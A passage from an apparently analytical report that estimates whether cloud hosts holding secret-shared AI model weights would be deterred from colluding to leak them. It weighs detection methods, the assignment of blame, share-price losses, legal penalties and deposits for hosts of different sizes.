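Other tests need no such preparation. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure factual questions that a model answers consistently, though sometimes wrongly. In a comparison of four models, each repeated its own earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time. Over many questions, that difference is enough to tell models apart.

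Fang and colleagues designed the test for customers who suspect a reseller of supplying a cheaper model than it advertises. Across 16 commercial services, the test detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a reseller, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine model. Once the questions are ready, testing GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

A developer looking for stolen weights has the opposite goal of showing that a service with a different name runs its model. If the test missed a substitution, the developer would accuse the service falsely, and if the test raised a false alarm, the developer would miss a theft. Neither error happened in these trials, but if the trials were independent, the true rates could still be as high as about 2% for false accusations and 17% for missed thefts.

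The chance of missing a theft may be much higher in practice, because a test can fail to recognize a model run with different settings. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined honest providers that run the advertised model with different but permitted settings. Fang and colleagues' test wrongly rejected the genuine model in 67.5% of audits with one such setting. The paper's own method compares a service with every permitted configuration. It kept false accusations within its 5% limit and separated genuine models from substitutes almost perfectly in tests on eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5. But it requires a list of permitted configurations, which doesn't exist for a stolen model.

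A thief may also have trained the model further. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 600 public models to find which were derived from others. They identified 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models they flagged were in fact derived. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test models whose origin someone had tried to hide.

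A positive result would also be less reliable in a search of the whole market, where almost no service runs the leaked model. Suppose a developer tests 200 services, one of which runs its model, and the test wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about ten services that don't run the model. The developer could use these results to decide which services to investigate, but not to accuse any of them.

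Stronger evidence can come from the developer's training records. Language models remember examples seen late in training slightly better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues use this pattern in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) to check whether a suspect model's memory matches the order of the developer's training data. They tested more than 40 modified versions of public models. For all but six, an unrelated model would have had at most about a one-in-100-million chance of matching the order as well. The models had 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, so the method still needs testing on larger ones.

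Comparing the weights directly is even more reliable. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which such comparisons were nearly perfect and tests based on a model's answers were clearly less reliable. The tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) can give the exact probability that two independently trained models would look so similar. A court could order a host to hand over its weights for comparison, but the developer would first need enough evidence to bring a case.

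An 80% chance of identifying the model is therefore reasonable, perhaps cautious, if the hosts sell public access to it. If they use the model only internally, the developer has no answers to test and would need an insider to reveal the model's existence and perhaps supply a copy.

### Deciding which hosts to blame

Identifying the model does not show who leaked it, because the rebuilt weights are the same whichever hosts combined their weight shares. With a threshold of 3 of 5 hosts, ten groups of three could have leaked the model, and each host belongs to six of them. The table assumes that only the minimum number of hosts took part and that every group is equally likely.

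| Hosts needed to rebuild the weights | Possible groups | Chance that a given host took part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 10 | 40% |
| 3 of 5 | 10 | 60% |
| 4 of 5 | 5 | 80% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 100% |

With a threshold of 3 of 5, each host has a 60% chance of being guilty, which seems high enough to win a civil case against it. But the same reasoning would make all five hosts liable, including the two innocent ones, so a court would probably want evidence against each one.

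Even with a threshold of 5 of 5, a leak would not prove that the hosts colluded if the developer keeps a complete copy, because the developer's own staff or an intruder could have leaked that copy. If that is as likely as collusion, the chance that any given host took part falls from 100% to 50%.

A host can also claim that the developer fabricated the evidence. In *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, Goyal, Song and Srinivasan imagine a server that sells its part of a customer's secret. With ordinary secret sharing, the customer can't prove the sale in court, because the customer created all the parts and could have produced the evidence itself.

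One solution is to give each server a part that includes information the customer has never seen. If a server leaks its part, the customer may be able to prove that the server did it. This works only against groups too small to rebuild the secret. Larger groups can leak the secret "without leaving a meaningful tracing target", according to *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026). In *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) found gaps in the guarantees of earlier schemes even for small groups.

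For backups, the developer could make a slightly different copy of the model for each group of hosts able to rebuild it. If any three of five hosts could do so, the developer would make ten copies and split each among three hosts, so that rebuilding it takes all three. Each host would store six weight shares, or about 3.4 terabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. If exactly three hosts colluded, the leaked copy would identify them, though they could still accuse the developer of leaking it.

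Customers and investors don't need the same proof as a court, and they may avoid every host under suspicion. A host may therefore be more likely to lose customers than to pay damages, at least where customers can leave without proving a breach of contract.

### What joint liability would change

The developer could instead require every host to pay if the model leaks from any of them, so it would not need to identify the culprits. In the example, p for this payment would rise from 16% to 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, and the colluding hosts' combined payments would have to exceed only 2.5 times V. The developer would still have to show that the leak did not start in its own systems.

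Honest hosts would object to paying for their competitors' misconduct. Gong and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their scheme, where servers that did not collude can face penalties if a secret can be reconstructed without every server's part. Hosts would also charge for the risk. If each host owed $1 billion after a leak and expected a 1% chance of one each year, it would want at least $10 million a year in extra fees.

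Joint liability can weaken deterrence. A host that expects the others to collude will owe the payment whether or not it joins them, so it has a reason to join and share the gain. Exempting the first host that reports the collusion would reduce this problem.

Courts are unlikely to impose joint liability on honest hosts that haven't accepted it by contract. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the California Supreme Court held two hunters liable for an injury when nobody could tell whose shot had caused it. But both hunters had fired carelessly, whereas an honest host would have done nothing wrong.

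### How much corporate fraud comes to light

Nobody has measured how often secret collusion between hosts is detected, but *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how often corporate fraud is detected. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them unusually closely. The paper assumes that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other large companies, so any extra fraud then found among the former clients was fraud that normally stays hidden.

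For example, if fraud surfaces at 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, normal scrutiny finds at most a third of it. The true proportion is lower if the extra scrutiny of the Andersen clients also missed some. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is that normal scrutiny finds 33% of fraud, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Their four measures of misconduct give figures from 29% to 52%.

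Collusion between hosts could easily have a lower detection rate. The study covers large listed US companies, whose accounts auditors check every year. False accounts leave a public record, and managers often have to keep falsifying them. Hosts can copy weights in minutes, without anything having to appear in their accounts. False accounts also leave little doubt about which company published them, so the 33% is comparable to p as a whole, not just to the chance that someone notices a leak.

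On the other hand, collusion involves at least two companies, and any of them can report the others. Deng and colleagues hope for such betrayals, which do sometimes happen but can take years. Dyck and colleagues mention the auction house Sotheby's, which hid from its shareholders that it was fixing prices with its rival Christie's. The price-fixing began in 1993 and came out in 2000, after Christie's gave prosecutors evidence in return for amnesty.

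### Losses that come years later

At the 10% discount rate used earlier, a loss ten years away counts for 1/1.1¹⁰, or 39%, of the same loss today. The table applies this to the 16% chance in the example.

| Years until the hosts pay | Present value of a $1 billion loss | Equivalent chance of paying immediately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 16% |
| 3 | $0.75 billion | 12% |
| 7 | $0.51 billion | 8% |
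| 10 | $0.39 billion | 6% |

Delay can also remove some penalties. US prosecutors generally have five years from the offence to bring charges, so a leak discovered in the seventh year might not lead to a criminal fine. The developer has three years to sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, but that period starts only when it discovers the theft or should have discovered it. By then, the hosts may have deleted their logs, or their owners may have sold the business, as Crypto AG's did.

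### A range for p

How the hosts use the model affects p more than anything else. The chances in the table are judgements, not measurements.

| How the hosts use the model | Someone notices | Model identified | Hosts blamed | p | Loss needed per $1 gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privately, with few people involved | 10% | 90% | 60% | 5% | $18.50 |
| They sell copies to several buyers | 50% | 80% | 40% | 16% | $6.25 |
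| They sell public access | 95% | 90% | 70% | 60% | $1.67 |

Private use of the leaked weights is hard to notice, but an insider who reports it can probably identify both the model and the hosts. Anyone who sells public access is exposed almost at once, though their partners may be harder to identify.

A reasonable range for p is therefore 5% to 60%, with 16% as a middle value. The low end matters most for an unreleased model, because private research is the use most likely to make such a model worth billions to the hosts. If discovery also took ten years, a 5% chance would deter the hosts only about as much as a 2% chance of paying immediately, and deterring them would take a loss of about $48 for every $1 they gained.

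## A worked estimate for large, medium and small hosts

How much a host can lose depends first on what the company is worth. Three round values cover the range of likely hosts: $3 trillion for a large host, $30 billion for a medium one and $0.5 billion for a small one.

Real companies exist at roughly each of these sizes. In late November 2026, Microsoft was worth $3.67 trillion, Google's parent Alphabet $3.50 trillion and Amazon $2.79 trillion, according to Infobae's *El poder de las tecnológicas* (2026). MarketBeat's *CoreWeave (NASDAQ:CRWV) Stock Jumps 4.8%* puts CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to developers, at $25.4 billion in early December. International Business Times' *Nebius Stock Surges 15% Ahead of Thursday Earnings* puts its competitor Nebius at about $38.9 billion in November. MarketBeat's *Insider Selling* puts Rackspace at $545 million. These companies only illustrate the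 sizes, and nothing suggests that any of them would collude.

The baseline loss is the 1.3% fall in share price that Maréchal and colleagues found after data breaches. The values of V ($0.1 billion, $1 billion and $10 billion) are based partly on Epoch AI's estimates of how quickly free models catch up. The values of p are judgements, though their range includes the 33% that Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud.

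### Break-even probabilities for pairs of hosts

Suppose a developer splits a model between two hosts and it takes both to rebuild the weights. A fall of 1.3% costs a large host $39 billion, a medium host $390 million and a small host $6.5 million. If the model is worth $1 billion to two large hosts,

p* = 1 / (39 + 39) = 1.3%.

(It is a coincidence that this equals the fall in share price.) For two medium hosts,

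p* = 1 / (0.39 + 0.39) = 128%,

so no detection rate deters them. Even if discovery were certain, they would gain $1 billion, lose $780 million and come out $220 million ahead.

For one large and one small host, p* is 1 / (39 + 0.0065), or 2.6%. The small host has almost nothing to lose, but it can't collude alone. If p is 16%, the large host expects to lose $6.2 billion, and the small host can't cover that loss from a $1 billion gain.

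| Pair of hosts | Combined loss | p* if V is $0.1 billion | p* if V is $1 billion | p* if V is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large | $78 billion | 0.13% | 1.3% | 13% |
| One large, one medium | $39.4 billion | 0.25% | 2.5% | 25% |
| One large, one small | $39 billion | 0.26% | 2.6% | 26% |
| Two medium | $780 million | 13% | 128% | 1,280% |
| One medium, one small | $397 million | 25% | 252% | 2,520% |
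| Two small | $13 million | 770% | 7,700% | 77,000% |

The losses in the table include only the fall in share price, because that fall already reflects the profit lost from a cancelled hosting contract.

Rounding the companies' market values makes little difference. With the unrounded values, p* at a V of $1 billion is 1.1% for Microsoft and Alphabet and 120% for CoreWeave and Nebius. Using Maréchal and colleagues' second statistical method also makes little difference. It gives a fall of about 1.2%, which raises p* for two medium hosts from 128% to 141%.

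### Comparing p* with the chance of detection

The chance of detection was about 5% for hosts that use the model privately, 16% for hosts that sell copies to several buyers and 60% for hosts that sell public access.

If V is $1 billion, collusion is unprofitable for any pair that includes a large host, however the hosts use the model, because p* is below 5%. For all other pairs p* is above 100%, so collusion is always profitable. If discovery takes ten years, however, a 5% chance of discovery counts for only about 2%, and a large host with a small partner would profit from colluding, though two large hosts still would not.

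If V is only $0.1 billion, two medium hosts have a p* of 13%. They would lose money by selling copies but profit from private use. A medium host and a small one would lose money only if they sold public access.

Deterrence is weaker for a model worth $10 billion. Two large hosts have a p* of 13%, which is below the middle estimate of the chance of detection, 16%. But the hosts would probably use such a model for private research, where the chance of detection is only 5%. They would then expect to lose $3.9 billion and gain $10 billion.

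V also varies with the hosts' size, so some cells of the table are more realistic than others. Two small hosts could probably sell only a copy or two, which would put V nearer $0.1 billion, unless they found a government willing to pay billions.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows p* for a V of $1 billion when one assumption changes and the others stay at the baseline.

| Assumption | Two large | One large, one small | Two medium | Two small |
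|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: every host loses 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 128% | 7,700% |
| Large hosts lose nothing | No detection rate deters | 15,400% | 128% | 7,700% |
| Every host loses ten times as much | 0.13% | 0.26% | 12.8% | 770% |
| The hosts also pay a penalty of 3V | 1.2% | 2.4% | 26% | 100% |
| Small hosts lose everything | 1.3% | 2.5% | 128% | 100% |

#### No loss for large hosts

The verdict depends most on whether large hosts lose anything. Two large hosts are the safest pair in the table at a loss of 1.3%, but the least safe at a loss of zero, because they then risk nothing. Benaroch found no discernible drop in large providers' share prices, which is compatible with any loss from zero to about 0.7%.

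With a 16% chance of detection, two large hosts would have to lose a combined $6.25 billion if caught, or about 0.1% of each company's value, before a $1 billion model stopped being worth stealing. With a 5% chance, they would each have to lose 0.33%. If only one of the two hosts is large, it would have to lose twice as much, or about 0.2% at a 16% chance of detection and 0.67% at 5%. Share-price studies can't distinguish any of these losses from zero.

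The assumption that losses grow with a company's value may also be wrong. In Maréchal and colleagues' sample, the median loss after a data breach was $105 million. If two large hosts each lost only that much, p* would be about 480%.

Another estimate replaces the fall in share price with the loss of a single contract. Losing a contract like Amazon's with Anthropic would cost the host about $2.4 billion at a 25% margin, if another customer fills the capacity after a year. Two hosts that each lost such a contract would have a p* of 1/4.8, or 21%. That is too high for the middle value of p to deter them, so a developer can't safely rely on its own contract alone.

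#### A tenfold loss for deliberate misconduct

If investors punished collusion ten times as harshly as a breach, shares would fall by 13%, and p* for two medium hosts would drop from 128% to 12.8%, just low enough for a 16% chance of detection to deter them. But the evidence, mainly Armour and colleagues' British cases, supports a multiplier of only 1 to 5, with a best guess of 2.

At a multiple of 2, p* for the two medium hosts is 64%, so breach losses fall slightly short of deterring them even from selling public access. At a multiple of 5, p* is 26%. A 16% chance of detection would deter them only if the multiple were at least 8, which means each company would lose more than 10% of its value. Okta's value fell that much in October 2023, but Okta sells security, unlike most medium hosts.

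The multiple matters less for large hosts because the baseline loss already deters them in most cases. It could determine whether two of them are deterred from leaking a $10 billion model to use privately. Doubling their losses lowers p* to 6.4%, still just above the 5% chance of detection, but tripling them lowers it to 4.3%, which is low enough to deter them.

#### A legal penalty of three times the gain

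The maximum fine for stealing a trade secret would cost two medium hosts $3 billion if they gained $1 billion. Adding it to the fall in share price gives

p* = 1 / (0.78 + 3) = 26%.

This counts a small amount twice, because the 1.3% fall already includes the ordinary fines and settlements investors expect after a breach. If those made up the whole fall, p* would be 33%, so the true figure is between 26% and 33%. Anywhere in that range, a 16% chance of detection is too low for the penalty to deter the hosts.

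Combining the penalty with a larger fall in share price lowers p*. At a multiple of 2, p* is 1 / (1.56 + 3), or 22%, and at a multiple of 5 it is 14%. A p* of 14% is low enough to deter the hosts, provided they are almost sure to lose in court once caught.

Small hosts can't pay such a penalty. If they split the gain equally, each would owe $1.5 billion, three times what the company was worth. Together they can lose at most $1 billion, so p* is 100%.

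#### Ruin for small hosts

The last assumption suits a small company that sells only secure storage. Maréchal and colleagues excluded incidents at cybersecurity companies from their sample, so the 1.3% is a poor guide to a business that depends on trust. If collusion destroyed two such companies, they would lose $1 billion together, and p* would fall from 7,700% to 100%. Their expected loss would still be smaller than a $1 billion gain unless discovery was certain.

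The result is more encouraging for a released model worth $0.1 billion, where p* is 10% and a 16% chance of detection deters the hosts. Two small companies that could lose everything would then guard the released model better than two medium ones that lose 1.3%, for which p* is 13%.

### Choosing hosts by size

At a V of $1 billion, the baseline results depend on whether the pair includes a large host. Replacing one of two medium hosts with a large one lowers p* from 128% to 2.5%. Replacing both lowers it only to 1.3%. The developer should therefore make sure every set of hosts able to rebuild the weights includes at least one that would lose a lot from a breach.

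If the threshold is t, the developer can use at most t − 1 hosts that have little to lose. Suppose it splits a $1 billion model among two large and three medium hosts, any three of which can rebuild it. The three medium hosts would lose $1.17 billion together, so p* is 85%, and the two large hosts provide no protection. The developer has two ways to fix this:

- It can replace one medium host with a large one. Any three hosts then include at least one large host, and p* falls to 2.5%.
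- It can raise the threshold from three to four. This also lowers p* to 2.5%, but the developer can then afford to lose only one host instead of two.

Neither change is enough for an unreleased model worth $10 billion that the hosts would use privately. At a 5% chance of detection and a 1.3% loss, collusion would be unprofitable only if rebuilding the weights required at least six large hosts. Infobae's ranking has only five companies that large (worth more than $2 trillion), and only three of them, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, run large public clouds. If investors punished collusion twice as harshly as a breach, three hosts would be enough, but the developer would have to use all three companies and could not rebuild the weights if any one of them failed.

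A host's size is only a proxy for what it would lose. A $3 trillion company that can refill its data centres with new customers within weeks and keeps its other customers may lose less than a $30 billion one.

The amount a host could lose can also change quickly. International Business Times reports that Nebius's shares fell by about 53% between 18 June and 10 November 2026. If the loss from collusion is a fixed percentage of a company's value, a fall of that size more than doubles p*. Rackspace's shares traded between $0.39 and $8.60 within a year, according to MarketBeat. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company was worth about $0.1 billion at the low and $2.3 billion at the high. A developer that chose Rackspace when its shares were at their high could have lost most of this deterrent within months.

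Using two medium hosts doesn't spread this risk much, because their values tend to rise and fall together. In November 2026 CoreWeave, Nebius and a similar company, IREN, each rose by 20% to 24% in one day, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*. The cause was the return of the chief executive of Nvidia, which helps to finance all three. Managers used to movements of that size may not worry much about losing 1.3%.

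Security also differs between hosts. Asianet Newsable quotes Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, who had found only one AI cloud company of this type that separated its customers' data well enough for him to consider it. Weak security makes theft by outsiders easier. It also gives a colluding host a better excuse, because a court is more likely to believe that an intruder took the host's weight share if its defences are known to be poor.

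### The deposit that would deter two medium hosts

A developer that has to use two medium hosts could ask each for a deposit that it loses if it colludes. At a 16% chance of detection, a $1 billion gain stops being worthwhile once the combined loss exceeds 1/0.16, or $6.25 billion. The hosts would already lose $0.78 billion from the fall in their share prices, so the deposits have to cover the rest:

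deposit per host = (6.25 − 0.78) / 2 = $2.7 billion.

Each deposit is about 9% of a medium host's value and seven times what the host would lose from the fall in its share price. The table gives the deposit for other values of V and p.

| V | p = 5% | p = 16% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | $0.6 billion | None | None |
| $1 billion | $9.6 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.4 billion |
| $10 billion | $99.6 billion | $30.9 billion | $7.9 billion |

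For a $10 billion model, the required deposit is more than the host is worth unless the hosts sell public access. Delays in discovering a leak raise the deposits further. If discovery took seven years, the 16% chance would count as only about 8%, and each host would need to deposit nearly $6 billion to protect a $1 billion model.

#### Whether a host could post it

Companies of this size could raise $2.7 billion, but it would be a burden. According to International Business Times, Nebius raised about $2.8 billion in the period to 30 June 2026 by selling shares at an average price of $223.60. At November's price of about $155, it would have to sell roughly 7% of the company to fund one deposit.

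CoreWeave would find a deposit harder to fund. MarketBeat reports that the company has $9.11 of debt for every dollar of shareholders' equity, and only 44 cents of cash and other short-term assets for every dollar due within a year. It also plans to invest $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026. A deposit would be about 7% of that budget, so CoreWeave could probably find the money, but would then have less to spend on data centres.

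Customers currently pay deposits to hosts. CoreWeave's chief executive expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS*. A developer that pays in advance has nothing to withhold if it later discovers a leak. Paying in arrears would work somewhat like a deposit from the host, because the host would forfeit the money it was still owed. But CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN are all losing money and borrowing to grow, so they would want a higher price for waiting to be paid.

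The annual cost of a deposit is much less than the deposit, because the money can earn interest while it is locked up. Ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5% in December 2026, according to AktienCheck's *CoreWeave Aktie* (2026). If a host borrowed the $2.7 billion at 10% (an invented rate) and the deposit earned 5%, the difference would cost it about $137 million a year, or $274 million for both hosts. After four years, the total would exceed the $1 billion the model was worth to them. The hosts would pass this cost on, so the arrangement makes sense only if a leak would cost the developer much more than the hosts would gain.

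#### Who decides that a host has lost it

Yakira and colleagues suggest that an escrow service on a public blockchain such as Ethereum could hold the deposits, so nobody has to trust a bank or another company with them. But the rebuilt weights don't prove collusion if the developer keeps a complete copy, so two hosts would probably insist on an independent arbitrator. They would also object to the developer receiving the money, because it could earn $5.5 billion by faking a leak.

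If the money instead goes to a host that reports the collusion, one host could break into the other's systems, steal its weight share, and then falsely claim that the two had colluded. The arbitrator would have to distinguish theft from collusion.

Rewards for reporting could still make the deposits much smaller. If the rewards raised the chance of detection from 16% to 50%, each host would need to deposit only $0.6 billion. But Dong and colleagues showed that colluding companies can sign a secret contract that makes betrayal unprofitable, so the developer shouldn't count on the full increase.

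#### Deposits from large hosts

Large hosts can most easily post a deposit, but they don't need one if collusion would cost them 1.3% of their value. A deposit would protect the developer if collusion turned out to cost the hosts nothing. In that case, two large hosts would each have to deposit $3.1 billion to protect a $1 billion model at a 16% chance of detection, or $10 billion at a 5% chance. The larger deposit is only a third of a percent of each company's value.

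A large host might not have to put down a cash deposit, because it would almost certainly still be able to pay when a leak came to light. Instead, it could promise in the contract to pay a set amount, which American courts require to be a reasonable estimate of the developer's loss. However, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have little reason to accept such a clause while developers are competing for their capacity.
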